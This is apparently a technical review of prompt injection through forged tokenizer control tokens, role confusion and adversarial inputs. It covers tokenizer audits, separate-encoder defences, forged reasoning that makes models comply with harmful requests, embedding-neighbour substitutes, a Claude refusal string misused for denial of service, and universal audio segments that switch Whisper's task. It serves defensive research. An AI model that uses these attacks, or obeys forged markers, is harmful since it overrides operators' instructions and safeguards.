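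For the email service, *C* should contain the translation token *t*₁, the sales token *t*₂ and the boundary token that marks where the output begins. A customer who could write that boundary token might get the model to treat the rest of the email as the start of its own answer. If the developer began with an instruction-tuned model, *C* should also include that model's published chat markers, which may still have some effect after fine-tuning.

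### An audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the publisher's own code. They ran sample conversations through the templates of the remaining 256 to find each model's control tokens. They then put each token's written form in a user message and checked whether the tokenizer produced a reserved identifier. The written form appeared alone, in a sentence, repeated, or in variant Unicode characters.

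All 256 tokenizers failed, and 255 also failed when the researchers used the template call that serving software normally uses. Serving software doesn't necessarily correct this. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six markers on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common serving program. All six reached the model as reserved identifiers, whether they came from a user's message or a tool's output.

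The usual advice is to turn on the Hugging Face option split_special_tokens, which encodes the written forms of special tokens as ordinary text. With it enabled, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still forgeable. The option applies only to tokens that the model's publisher has registered as special, and many publishers do not register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. An agent (a model that acts by calling tools) receives web pages and other outside text between these markers.

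| Publisher | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

Zhan and colleagues found a similar result in a separate count. Among the 400 most downloaded chat models whose tokenizers load without custom code, 255 had at least one tool or reasoning marker that the option missed. Many of these models share a tokenizer configuration, so the researchers also counted configurations and found the gap in 33 of 67. They then forged a tool result using only markers that the option missed and tested it on four models. The attack succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the markers were encoded with their real token IDs than when the same characters were encoded as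 ordinary tokens, but it was weaker than a forged system message.

Both audits cover models that anyone can download and run. A company that offers a model only through its own interface controls the tokenizer and can reject control strings. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, supports this. According to the documentation of MaxText, a library for training models, two arguments determine whether tiktoken treats a typed marker as ordinary text, raises an error or converts it to the reserved token.

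Yang and colleagues also generated 16,415 altered spellings of control strings, with changes of case, added spaces, invisible characters and Unicode variants. Without a defence, 27.3% still produced a reserved identifier. With the option enabled, 5.1% did (18.3% for Qwen3.8-27B). Filters that searched for the known strings blocked all of them.

### Separate encoders for the template and the email

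Yang and colleagues encode untrusted text with a separate content encoder that doesn't recognize the written forms of reserved tokens. To make it, they copy the tokenizer, empty the table that maps control strings to reserved identifiers, and remove the step that adds start and end markers automatically. The subword model and vocabulary stay the same.

The template still needs its control tokens. The software fills in the template with placeholders in place of the messages, so any control string in the result must come from the template. It replaces those strings directly with their token identifiers. It passes the rest of the template and the messages through the content encoder in the longest possible stretches, so that ordinary text splits into the same tokens as before.

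| Part of the sequence | Standard tokenization | Separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that the template puts before the email | reserved identifier | reserved identifier |
| Ordinary words in the email | ordinary tokens | the same ordinary tokens |
| Copy of a marker typed in the email | reserved identifier | several ordinary tokens |
| Marker that the template puts after the email | reserved identifier | reserved identifier |

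Yang and colleagues call this nameless tokenization, because the reserved tokens keep their identifiers but have no names that someone could write in a message. The method doesn't change the model, which still receives every character of the email. As expected from this design, none of the 16,415 altered spellings produced a reserved identifier.

That guarantee holds only if the emptied table was the only possible source of the reserved identifiers. Zhan and colleagues found an exception in Kimi-K2, whose five tool markers are in the base vocabulary, where the subword model can produce them. They wrote an encoder that chooses the shortest way to split the text without using a reserved identifier. Such a split always exists because this kind of vocabulary has a token for every byte.

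They also warn against the shortcut of sending text directly to the subword model. The shortcut appears to work on the plain control strings that a developer would probably test, but it skips the steps that prepare the text. As a result, it drops leading spaces, returns nothing for emoji and loses some accents, which would be a problem for a French translation service.

### What filtering does to the text

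The alternative is to alter the email before tokenizing it, as StruQ's filter does by deleting control strings. Yang and colleagues compared their method with three filters. One deletes control strings, another replaces them with a placeholder, and the third escapes them by substituting similar-looking characters.

On ordinary tasks without attacks, all of these methods caused almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy averaged 89.1% with standard tokenization and 88.9% with separate encoders. Both gave the models identical tokens, and the difference came from one model whose answers vary slightly between runs.

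The drawbacks appear when the text itself contains control strings, as a bug report about a chat program might. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about such text. The model had to copy a passage exactly, name the first control string in it, count the control strings, or replace each one with "REDACTED".

| Method | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
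| Standard tokenization | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Strip | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Separate encoders | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Standard tokenization does badly partly because a model that copies a marker produces the real token, which can end its reply. Stripping does worse because the answer is no longer in the text. Masking and escaping do slightly better than separate encoders on redaction, where the model doesn't need to know how the marker was spelled. The passages are artificial, so the test doesn't measure how often real text would cause these problems. A company that supports software developers would see control strings regularly, while few customers of a translation service would send one.

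Zhan and colleagues checked a similar encoder on more typical material, 562 harmless tool outputs from two agent tests, and it left every token unchanged.

### Attacks with and without the real identifier

Yang and colleagues then measured how much the reserved identifier contributes to an attack. They gave five models 296 items of sentiment classification, logical entailment and question answering. The system message stated the task, and the user message contained the data, which ended with an instruction to reply with a fixed string. An attack succeeded if that string appeared in the output.

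The attacks differed in what came before the instruction. The plain injection had no marker. The lookalike used misspelled markers that produced no reserved identifier. The forged user turn was a completion attack, which used the model's own turn markers to write a fake reply followed by a new request. The last two put the instruction in a forged system message or a forged tool result.

| Attack | Standard tokenization | Separate encoders |
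|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Lookalike | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Removing the identifier lowered the success rate of the forged user turn by only 7.1 points. Adding the markers as ordinary text had raised the success rate by 30.4 points over the plain injection, and misspelled markers worked just as well. Most of the 7.1 points came from Ministral-3-8B, which followed the forged turn every time with the real identifier and 67.2% of the time without it. On the other four models, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time either way. With a second instruction, worded as a request for a verification code, the average success rate was higher without the identifier (92.0%) than with it (90.8%).

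The forged tool result depends much more on the identifier, but only two of the five templates have a tool role. Ministral ignored the forgery under both methods. On Qwen3.8-27B, success fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

The forged system turn's average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0% when the identifiers were removed. It rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma 4 31B, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen. Yang and colleagues point out that without the identifiers, the same text remains inside the current user message. The system message in this test didn't tell the models to ignore instructions in the data, and chat models normally follow their users' requests. These models may therefore have been more likely to follow the forged instruction when it was part of the user's message.

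An attacker who knows the defence would gain little from this rise, since the forged user turn and the lookalike already succeeded about 93% of the time. But the rise shows that engineers cannot assume that blocking forgery in the tokenizer weakens every attack.

### Adding a sentence about the data

In a second series of tests, Yang and colleagues added a message telling the model to treat the user message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The effect varied greatly between models.

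| Model | Plain injection | Forged user turn, real identifier | Forged user turn, separate encoders | Lookalike, separate encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% | 54.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0% | 99.0% | 23.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

The forged turn is most dangerous on Llama and Ministral. Both follow the defensive message when the injection is plain text, but a real turn marker overrides it almost every time. Removing the identifier greatly reduces successful attacks on both models, though half still succeed on Llama. On GPT-OSS, neither the message nor the encoder has any useful effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that closing the identifier channel helps least when the prompt has no other defense. Their results for the defensive message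 do not include forged system turns.

The filters damage the text and add little protection against an attacker who adapts. Stripping does seem to protect some models better when the attacker uses the exact marker. On Ministral, it reduced the success rate of a forged user turn to 0.7%, compared with 23.3% for separate encoders, because it removes the look of a turn boundary as well as the identifier. But an attacker can get past the filter by misspelling the marker, and this lookalike succeeds 22.6% of the time. On Llama, the lookalike succeeds 54.1% of the time whichever method the developer uses.

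Yang and colleagues also tested three versions of one model, two of which other researchers had trained to separate instructions from data. One of the trained versions uses the method from *ASIDE*, which gives data different embeddings. It resisted almost every attack with either tokenizer, but its accuracy on clean items was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the version without this training. The other trained version marks each token's role with an extra embedding. For that version, separate encoders reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%.

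### Forged markers in a tool's output

Zhan and colleagues found that the identifier had a much larger effect when the attack came through a tool. In the InjecAgent test, an agent calls a tool and gets back a result containing an instruction to call a different, harmful tool. The researchers put this instruction in a forged system turn, kept the text identical, and changed only how the tokenizer encoded the markers.

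Encoding a marker as ordinary text also lengthens the sequence, which might by itself weaken an attack. A control kept the real markers but split ordinary words elsewhere to match the token count. Its results were within 1.7 points of the normal attack's, so the added length had little effect.

| Model | Real identifiers | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Roles named in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
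| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

These results are for harmful tool calls. In a second set of attacks, meant to steal data, the identifier raised the success rate by 39 to 66 points on the first three models and had almost no effect on Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B's reasoning seems to make up for a missing identifier. When the researchers turned reasoning off, the rate of harmful tool calls fell to 35.8% with ordinary tokens but rose slightly with real identifiers.

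The two papers report opposite results for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the identifiers made a forged system turn much stronger in Yang and colleagues' test and much weaker here. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely cause is where the data was placed. In Yang and colleagues' test, the remaining text was in a user message, where requests normally appear. Here it was in a tool result, where a request has less authority unless a real marker ends that result. An email service that puts emails in user messages should therefore not assume that the agent results apply to it.

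Zhan and colleagues also let an attacker search for other spellings of the markers after the encoder had blocked the real ones. On Llama, the best of these raised the success rate to 92.2%, close to the 98.0% without the defence. An encoder can therefore block the real markers completely and still leave an attacker with an alternative that works nearly as well.

### A private task token

Unlike a chat marker, the translation token *t*₁ has no published written form, but it can have a private one. Software libraries commonly require a string when a developer adds a token, and they store it in the same table as the other control strings. If the service joins this string and the email before tokenizing them, a customer who types the string in the email gets *V*, the token's number. The attack works only if the customer guesses the string or finds it in a leaked file.

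The developer can avoid this by assembling the sequence from token identifiers. The service encodes the email separately, using an encoder with no control strings, and then puts *V* in front. The base vocabulary ends at *V* − 1, so the encoder's subword model cannot produce *V* from any text. Before running the model, the software can also check the encoded email for any identifier in the set *C* and stop if it finds one. This check takes very little time and would catch a mistake in the encoder, including one like the Kimi-K2 problem.

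kouteiheika's description therefore holds for a service built this way. It does not hold for a developer who adds the token and then uses the tokenizer's default settings, or for one who relies on split_special_tokens without registering the new token as special.

Neither paper tested task tokens, so it isn't known what a forged one would do in the middle of an email. In training, the token always came first, so a second one later in the input would be unfamiliar to the model. It might have no effect, or it might switch the task from that point on. Zhan and colleagues' measurements suggest that the risk grows with training. They compared three instruction-tuned models with their base versions. When the forged markers had their real identifiers, each tuned model preferred the attacker's tool more strongly than its base version did.

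### Routes around the encoder

A safe encoder protects only text that passes through it. Some serving programs also accept lists of token identifiers, which is how both research groups sent their test prompts. If the company offered this interface to customers, a customer could include *V* in the list without typing any string. Yang and colleagues place such callers outside the scope of any tokenizer defence. The comparison with *C* still works if the software applies it to incoming identifiers as well as encoded text.

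Stored prompts are easier to overlook. Suppose the service encodes an email correctly, saves the complete prompt as text, and retries after the first run fails. If the retry sends the saved text through the standard tokenizer, a marker typed in the email becomes a real reserved token. The difference would not be visible in the log, because both token sequences decode to the same characters. The service can prevent this by saving the email separately from the template or by saving the token identifiers instead of the text.

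The same problem can arise between two models. If an email contains a control string, a faithful translation of it will contain that string too. If another model summarises the translation, that model's software has to treat the text as untrusted, even though it came from the company's own system. Zhan and colleagues' encoder likewise depends on the developer correctly labelling which parts of a prompt came from outside.

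### Control strings that vendors documented

Some control strings work without a forged identifier because the vendor designed its system to respond to the text. An earlier version of *Handle streaming refusals*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave developers such a string to use as a test prompt. They could use it to check that their programs handled the refusal signal sent when Anthropic's safety classifiers stop a reply. The document also warned that refusals would continue until the developer removed or changed the refused message.

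*Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, by the security researcher Frichette, explains how others could misuse this string. It worked from anywhere in the model's input, including a retrieved document or a tool's output. If an application saved the conversation and sent it again with each new message, one copy of the string could block every later reply. An attacker could stop the model this way but not choose what it did. Frichette calls this a risk in how applications use Claude rather than a vulnerability in Claude itself. He reports that Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026, and Anthropic's current page no longer includes the string.

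The original Qwen3 models have a switch that attackers could use in a similar way. According to Qwen's *Quickstart*, developers can turn off the model's reasoning with a setting in the chat template, and users can do so by adding a slash command to their message. If a conversation contains several such commands, the model follows the most recent one. An email pasted into a user message comes after the operator's system message, so a command in the email would be more recent than one in the system message. Olejnik, a security researcher, warned that processing commands in user input is a known risk. Qwen's later Instruct and Thinking models, from July 2025, each support only one mode.

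The slash command consists of ordinary characters, and the model learned its meaning in training. Separate encoders would pass it through unchanged, because it does not depend on a reserved identifier.

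## Imitating a control token without using it

An encoder that cannot produce *V* from an email still passes on the rest of the email, including any text that acts like a control token without being one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, misspelled markers acted like turn boundaries and succeeded 93% of the time without any reserved identifier. An attacker may not even need text that resembles a marker, because a model can also infer who is speaking from how the text reads.

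Ye and colleagues call this failure role confusion, in which text from an untrusted source resembles the text of a trusted role and gains that role's authority. When Schneier (2026) recommended their work in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, a reader replied that role tags looked like in-band signalling. Phone phreaks exploited in-band signalling by reproducing the control tone itself, but these attackers did not have to reproduce the tag.

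### Forged reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The chat template gives this reasoning its own role, and developers train the model to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues used a second model to write fake reasoning in the target model's usual style, concluding that the request was allowed. They then placed this text in a user's message or a web page. They made only one attempt per attack and had no access to the weights.

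Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. With the bare requests or standard jailbreaks, the models complied at most 4% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the average compliance rate to about 60%. The rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for three versions of GPT-5. The attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other companies. All of these models have successors, and Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to recognise this particular pattern.

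In another test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a secret file. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. Forgeries that justified the request with an irrelevant fact, such as the user's clothing, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those with plausible arguments. When the second model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept their arguments, success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting could also have made them less persuasive, but the results for absurd arguments suggest that persuasion contributed little.

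### Probes trained on identical text

These results show what the models did, but not whether they had taken the forgery for their own reasoning. To investigate this, Ye and colleagues trained role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position. For a hidden state *h*, the probability of role *r* is

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

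where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights *w* and the constants *b*. The model itself does not change.

Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe, because user messages have user tags and also sound like requests. A probe could learn to recognise requests and still appear to detect the tag. Ye and colleagues instead put each of 250 passages of web text under system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. Every passage occurred equally often with each label, so its style, topic and wording could not help the probe predict the role. The researchers also left out the hidden states of the tags themselves and added filler text so that the probe could not infer the role from position.

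*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows why such precautions matter. It studies probes that detect injected text in an agent's tool results. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only seven numbers about position and text length, and nothing from inside the model, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test. Its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the researchers compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection.

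Training the role probe on identical passages under different role tags ensures that it learns from the tags, but does not determine how it responds to writing unlike those passages. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also recognised roles in real conversations. However, style and tags agree in correctly tagged conversations, so this check cannot show which of the two the probe is responding to.

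### A conversation about tomatoes

To separate the effect of the tags from that of the text, the researchers changed the tags on a short conversation and kept its text the same. In the conversation, a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The figures are the average probability that the probe gave to each text's original role.

| Text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
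|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning, read as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's answers, read as assistant text | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The beginner's questions, read as user text | 74% | 75% | 82% |

In the last column, the reasoning had a genuine user tag, but the probe gave the user role only 2%. Although the probe was trained only on the effects of tags, it followed style over the tag when they conflicted. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way.

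They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, putting everything in tool tags, as in an attack through a web page. The probes still gave the user's messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, compared with 84% to almost 100% under the correct tags. The tool tags did lower the probability, but by no more than about 12 percentage points.

The same probes helped to identify which features of style mattered in the forged reasoning.

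| What the rewrite changed | Read as reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns such as "we" | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

The exact values are uncertain. Ye and colleagues label them as results for gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last success rates match the averages they report across all six models, and elsewhere they give 29% rather than 20% for the fully rewritten text. The order of the success rates is still informative, particularly the effect of a single two-word phrase.

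Even one ordinary token could change how the model read the text. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a sentence. Only the version without a space strongly raised the probability of reasoning. A token that regularly follows a marker in training can evidently take on some of the marker's meaning.

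### When confusion predicts success

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the probe's reading predicted an attack's success. Across 626 attempts with original and rewritten forgeries, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the least reasoning-like probe readings to 90% in the group with the most reasoning-like readings.

To test ordinary agent attacks, the researchers placed the same upload command in 212 different frames. Some frames declared in plain words that the text came from the user, and others imitated chat formats or gave no role. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command read least like user text and 70% when it read most like it. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the role the frame declared. In their statistical model, each rise of ten percentage points in how much the command read like user text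 multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

This experiment changed the declared role and the formatting but not the command's wording, so it supports the broad claim that attackers control cues to a text's role, but not the narrower claim that style is the decisive cue. The trials also used only one model, and a frame that makes the text seem more like the user's may help the attack in other ways.

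### How far the explanation reaches

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a weaker relationship when the attacks were more varied. They compared five internal signals on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They also separated successful attacks from failed ones.

| AUROC against harmless inputs | Role probe, Qwen | Role probe, Gemma | Attention Tracker, Qwen | Attention Tracker, Gemma |
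|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 0.707 | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| Successful attacks | 0.822 | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.887 |
| Unsuccessful attacks | 0.631 | 0.757 | 0.691 | 0.636 |

The role probe scored higher on successful attacks than on failed ones for both models, as expected if role confusion helps attacks succeed. But Attention Tracker, which measures how much attention shifts from the trusted task to the untrusted text, identified successful attacks better than the probe did. Role confusion therefore seems to contribute to successful injections but not fully explain them. Some attacks may draw the model's attention without being mistaken for a more privileged role.

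The comparison is not a replication. Gupta and Tembey measured how much the untrusted text read like system text inside a user message, whereas Ye and colleagues measured how much a tool result read like user text. An attack that impersonates a user could score low on Gupta and Tembey's measure. Their attacks also varied in wording and purpose, while Ye and colleagues kept the command constant. The lower scores therefore limit how far the probe's success generalises, but they do not refute the original experiment.

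Other work challenges the emphasis on style more directly. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, asked models who had sent a piece of text. Some conversations had misleading content but no markers, and others had misleading markers around random text. Every model was often wrong in both cases, but some relied more on content and others more on structure. This agrees with Zhan and colleagues' tests, in which removing the reserved identifier greatly weakened attacks on three of four model families, a change that would have had little effect if style alone set the role.

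Attacks that combine both cues still work on recent models. Edelman and colleagues put fake user messages, with boundary markers written as ordinary text, into tool results. GPT-5.4 carried out a malicious task 47.8% of the time when the fake message requested it and 49.8% of the time when the real user did. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 29.7% and 28.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 complied less often with the fake message (43.2%) than with the real user (65.5%). The tests let the attacker insert any text, which a real tool might filter.

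A model could avoid all these mistakes by finding the last genuine boundary marker and reading the role beside it, which Edelman and colleagues say even a two-layer network can do. But a model can handle ordinary training conversations without learning that rule, because style and approximate structure give the same answers there. Training against one kind of imitation may not teach the rule either. After Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist attacks based on content, it was still vulnerable to attacks based on structure.

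### Ordinary tokens with similar embeddings

Imitation can also work with a single token. A reserved token affects the network through its embedding, so an ordinary token with a similar embedding might have a similar effect. A tokenizer that keeps reserved tokens out of an email would still let the ordinary token through.

Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing the embedding at each forged marker and leaving the rest of the input unchanged. The table shows how often the agent then called the attacker's harmful tool.

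| Embedding at the marker's position | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The real marker's | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's text pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |

On Llama, the nearest ordinary token had the full effect of the real marker. On Qwen, it scored 78.2%, the same as the marker's characters split into ordinary tokens. A similar embedding is therefore sometimes enough to imitate the marker.

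An attacker cannot edit embeddings directly but can type the neighbouring token. Zhan and colleagues searched for substitutes that contained no reserved identifier, and the best ones on three of the four model families were such neighbours. On GLM-4.5, attacks using the neighbour succeeded 70.4% of the time, close to the 72.0% for an undefended model. The best of six simple respellings reached 26.3%.

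The last row of the table shows that, on both models, a different reserved token worked about as well as the marker it replaced. The email service's software should therefore reject every reserved identifier in an encoded email, including those its own template never uses.

How a developer creates a task token may affect whether it has close neighbours. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that random starting values for new markers made the larger of two models unstable in training. The developers instead started each marker at the average embedding of the pieces of its written form. A translation token that starts at the embedding of "translate" also begins near ordinary words, and it may stay there if training moves it only a little. By contrast, the DefensiveTokens of Chen and colleagues ended up far from every word.

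A developer can check this after training by comparing the embedding of *t*₁ with the embedding of each of the *V* ordinary tokens. The developer can then include the closest words in training emails whose correct output is still a French translation, since those words can't simply be banned from emails. A large distance would not rule out imitation that arises in later layers.

### What could stand in for a task token

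None of these studies tested a task token, so how far their results apply is a matter of inference. A simple invented model helps to show what matters. Suppose a network decides whether text is its own reasoning from the score

*z* = *a* · *T* + *b* · *S*

where *T* is +1 under a reasoning tag and −1 under a user tag, and *S* measures how much the text sounds like reasoning. A positive *z* means that the network treats the text as reasoning. In training, *S* is about +1 for reasoning and −1 for user messages, so it agrees with *T*.

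If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the network classifies all the training text correctly. But a user message that sounds like reasoning has a score of −1 + 2 = 1, so the network classifies it as reasoning. Raising *a* to 3 lowers that score to −1, but exaggerating the forgery's style until *S* is 2 brings it back to 1. Such exaggeration is realistic. In Ye and colleagues' tests, forged reasoning registered as reasoning at 79%, compared with 68% for the model's own reasoning.

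For the email service, let *T* be +1 for the translation token *t*₁ and −1 for the sales token *t*₂, and let *S* measure how much the input resembles a typical translation job. Text in a given role usually has its own style, but text under an arbitrary task token need not. If the same emails appear under both tokens, *S* is unrelated to *T*, so training should push *b* towards zero. But if each token appears with a different kind of email, the two cues agree again, and the network may rely on *S*.

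Balanced emails do not remove every cue, because one task produces French sentences and the other produces "yes" or "no". An email that contains what looks like a completed sales check, with a message followed by a verdict, might lead the translation model to continue in that form. The attacker would not need to know *V* or its private string, only what the service's answers look like, which any customer can see.

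The training loss may add to this weakness. During training, the model also sees the earlier output, and a few correct French words are enough to identify the task. It therefore needs *t*₁ mainly to begin correctly. If an email got the model to begin with the wrong kind of answer, *t*₁ might not correct it. Training on emails that contain verdicts, copied prompts and other material typical of the sales task, all paired with French translations, should make a wrong first word less likely.

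### A test with two task tokens

A developer could test this inference by training three versions of the two-task model. The first version's training data would pair each token with different kinds of email, the second's would pair both tokens with the same emails, and the third's would also include emails containing material typical of the other task. All three should use the same base model and number of examples.

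The test emails would come in matched sets, like Kale and Vishwanath's probes. Each set would have a plain email, a copy with added material typical of the other task, and a copy with an added unrelated passage of equal length and similar formatting. Neither addition would contain a command, because the test is about whether text can imitate a token's effect, not whether the model obeys instructions in the email. The developer would run every set under both tokens and count how often the output belonged to the wrong task. If only the task-like material raised that count, length and formatting could not explain the increase.

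Probes could show whether the model's internal representation of the task token changes as well. The developer would train them on the same neutral passages under *t*₁ and *t*₂, then apply them to the test emails. Edelman and colleagues found that role probes worked even when trained on conversations made of random tokens, so the passages need not relate to either task. Imitation would be a likely explanation if task-like material shifted the probe readings towards the wrong token and wrong outputs became more common as the readings shifted.

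A separate trial would supply the first word of the wrong task's output and let the model continue, to test whether the token still controls the rest. Another would insert the ordinary words nearest to *t*₁ into emails under *t*₂. If balanced training removes the cue, the second version should switch tasks less often than the first. If outputs also provide a cue, the third should do better than the second. If the model never switched tasks in 1,000 independent emails, the switching rate on similar emails would be below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

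## Searching for inputs that override the task setting

An attacker who has a model's weights can run a program to search for inputs that override its task token. These inputs don't have to resemble anything a person would write or say. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, ran such a search on OpenAI's speech recogniser, which takes its task from a reserved token. Their experiment tests a task token more directly than any of the text studies described so far.

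### A token the attacker cannot write

Whisper's encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes text one token at a time, drawing on the encoder's output and the text it has already written. Before the decoder starts, the software gives it reserved tokens that mark the start of the transcript, the language of the recording and the task. Given French speech, the decoder writes French text under the transcribe token and English text under the translate token.

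Someone who supplies only the recording cannot forge either token. The recording never passes through a tokenizer, so no sound can put an identifier into the decoder's input. The email service needs a carefully built encoder to get the same protection.

The decoder still has to combine the two inputs. It computes

*P*(*y*ₘ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁, *x*, *T*)

where *y*ₘ is the next token of the output, *x* is the recording and *T* is the task. On ordinary recordings, *T* had complete control. Raina and Gales ran Whisper on French test recordings and used a language detector to estimate the probability that each output was English. The average was 0% under the transcribe token and 100% under the translate token.

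### One sound for every recording

Raina and Gales searched for a short segment of sound, *z*, that would make Whisper translate when it was set to transcribe. They first ran Whisper under the translate token on many French recordings and kept its English outputs as targets, so they needed no human translations. They then looked for the segment that maximised

Σⱼ log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *z* ⊕ *x*ⱼ, transcribe)

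where *x*ⱼ is a recording, *y*ⱼ is Whisper's own translation of it, and ⊕ joins the segment to the front of the recording. The gradient of this sum shows how a small change to each number in the segment would affect the probability of the English text. The program adjusted all the numbers in the helpful direction, cut off any that exceeded a loudness limit, and repeated the process.

Because the sum covers many recordings, the resulting segment is universal, meaning an attacker can compute it once and play it before speech that nobody has recorded yet. Raina and Gales tested it on recordings they had not used in the search. They attacked the medium-sized Whisper (769 million parameters) and tried three attack strengths.

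| Setting | Segment length | Loudness limit | Probability of English | BLEU against English references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, no attack | none | none | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe, weak attack | 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe, medium attack | 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe, strong attack | 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate, no attack | none | none | 100% | 17.4 |

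Under the strong attack, the transcribe token had almost no influence, and the translations were about as good as those Whisper produces when set to translate. But most listeners would notice the added segment, which is five seconds of loud noise. Its amplitude limit of 2.0 is effectively no limit, because Whisper's standard software scales recordings to values between −1 and 1. The weak attack is more worrying in practice, because it switched the task for over two-fifths of the recordings with a brief, fairly quiet sound. Raina and Gales joined the segments to the recordings digitally, so the results don't show how well the attacks would work through a loudspeaker and a microphone.

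They also computed strong segments for three other languages. The average probability of English was 95.5% for German, 95.4% for Russian and 98.1% for Korean. These translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones (for German, BLEU fell from 18.9 to 13.0), partly because Whisper added words nobody had spoken. In Russian, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. Raina and Gales suggest that the search sometimes finds a sound that Whisper recognizes as a phrase.

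### Why the switch was all or nothing

The average was 42.9% because the weak attack switched about 43% of the recordings to English and left the rest in French, not because every transcript mixed the two languages. A language detector is weak evidence for this on its own, because it tends to give high confidence scores for any full sentence. But translation quality changed abruptly at the same point, with reasonable BLEU scores for the outputs classed as English and very low ones for the rest. Stronger segments switched more recordings without producing half-translated transcripts.

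The study did not investigate the mechanism, but a likely explanation is that decoding software commonly picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose a segment raises the probability of an English first word from 5% to 45%, while a French word has the other 55%. The transcript still starts in French and looks normal. If a slightly stronger segment raises the probability of an English first word to 55%, the transcript starts in English, and each English word then makes another more likely to follow.

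The email translator could fail in the same way, because it needs the translation token *t*₁ mainly for its first word. A developer who records the probability of a wrong first token would see an attack getting closer to success before it shows in finished outputs.

### A sound that ends the transcript

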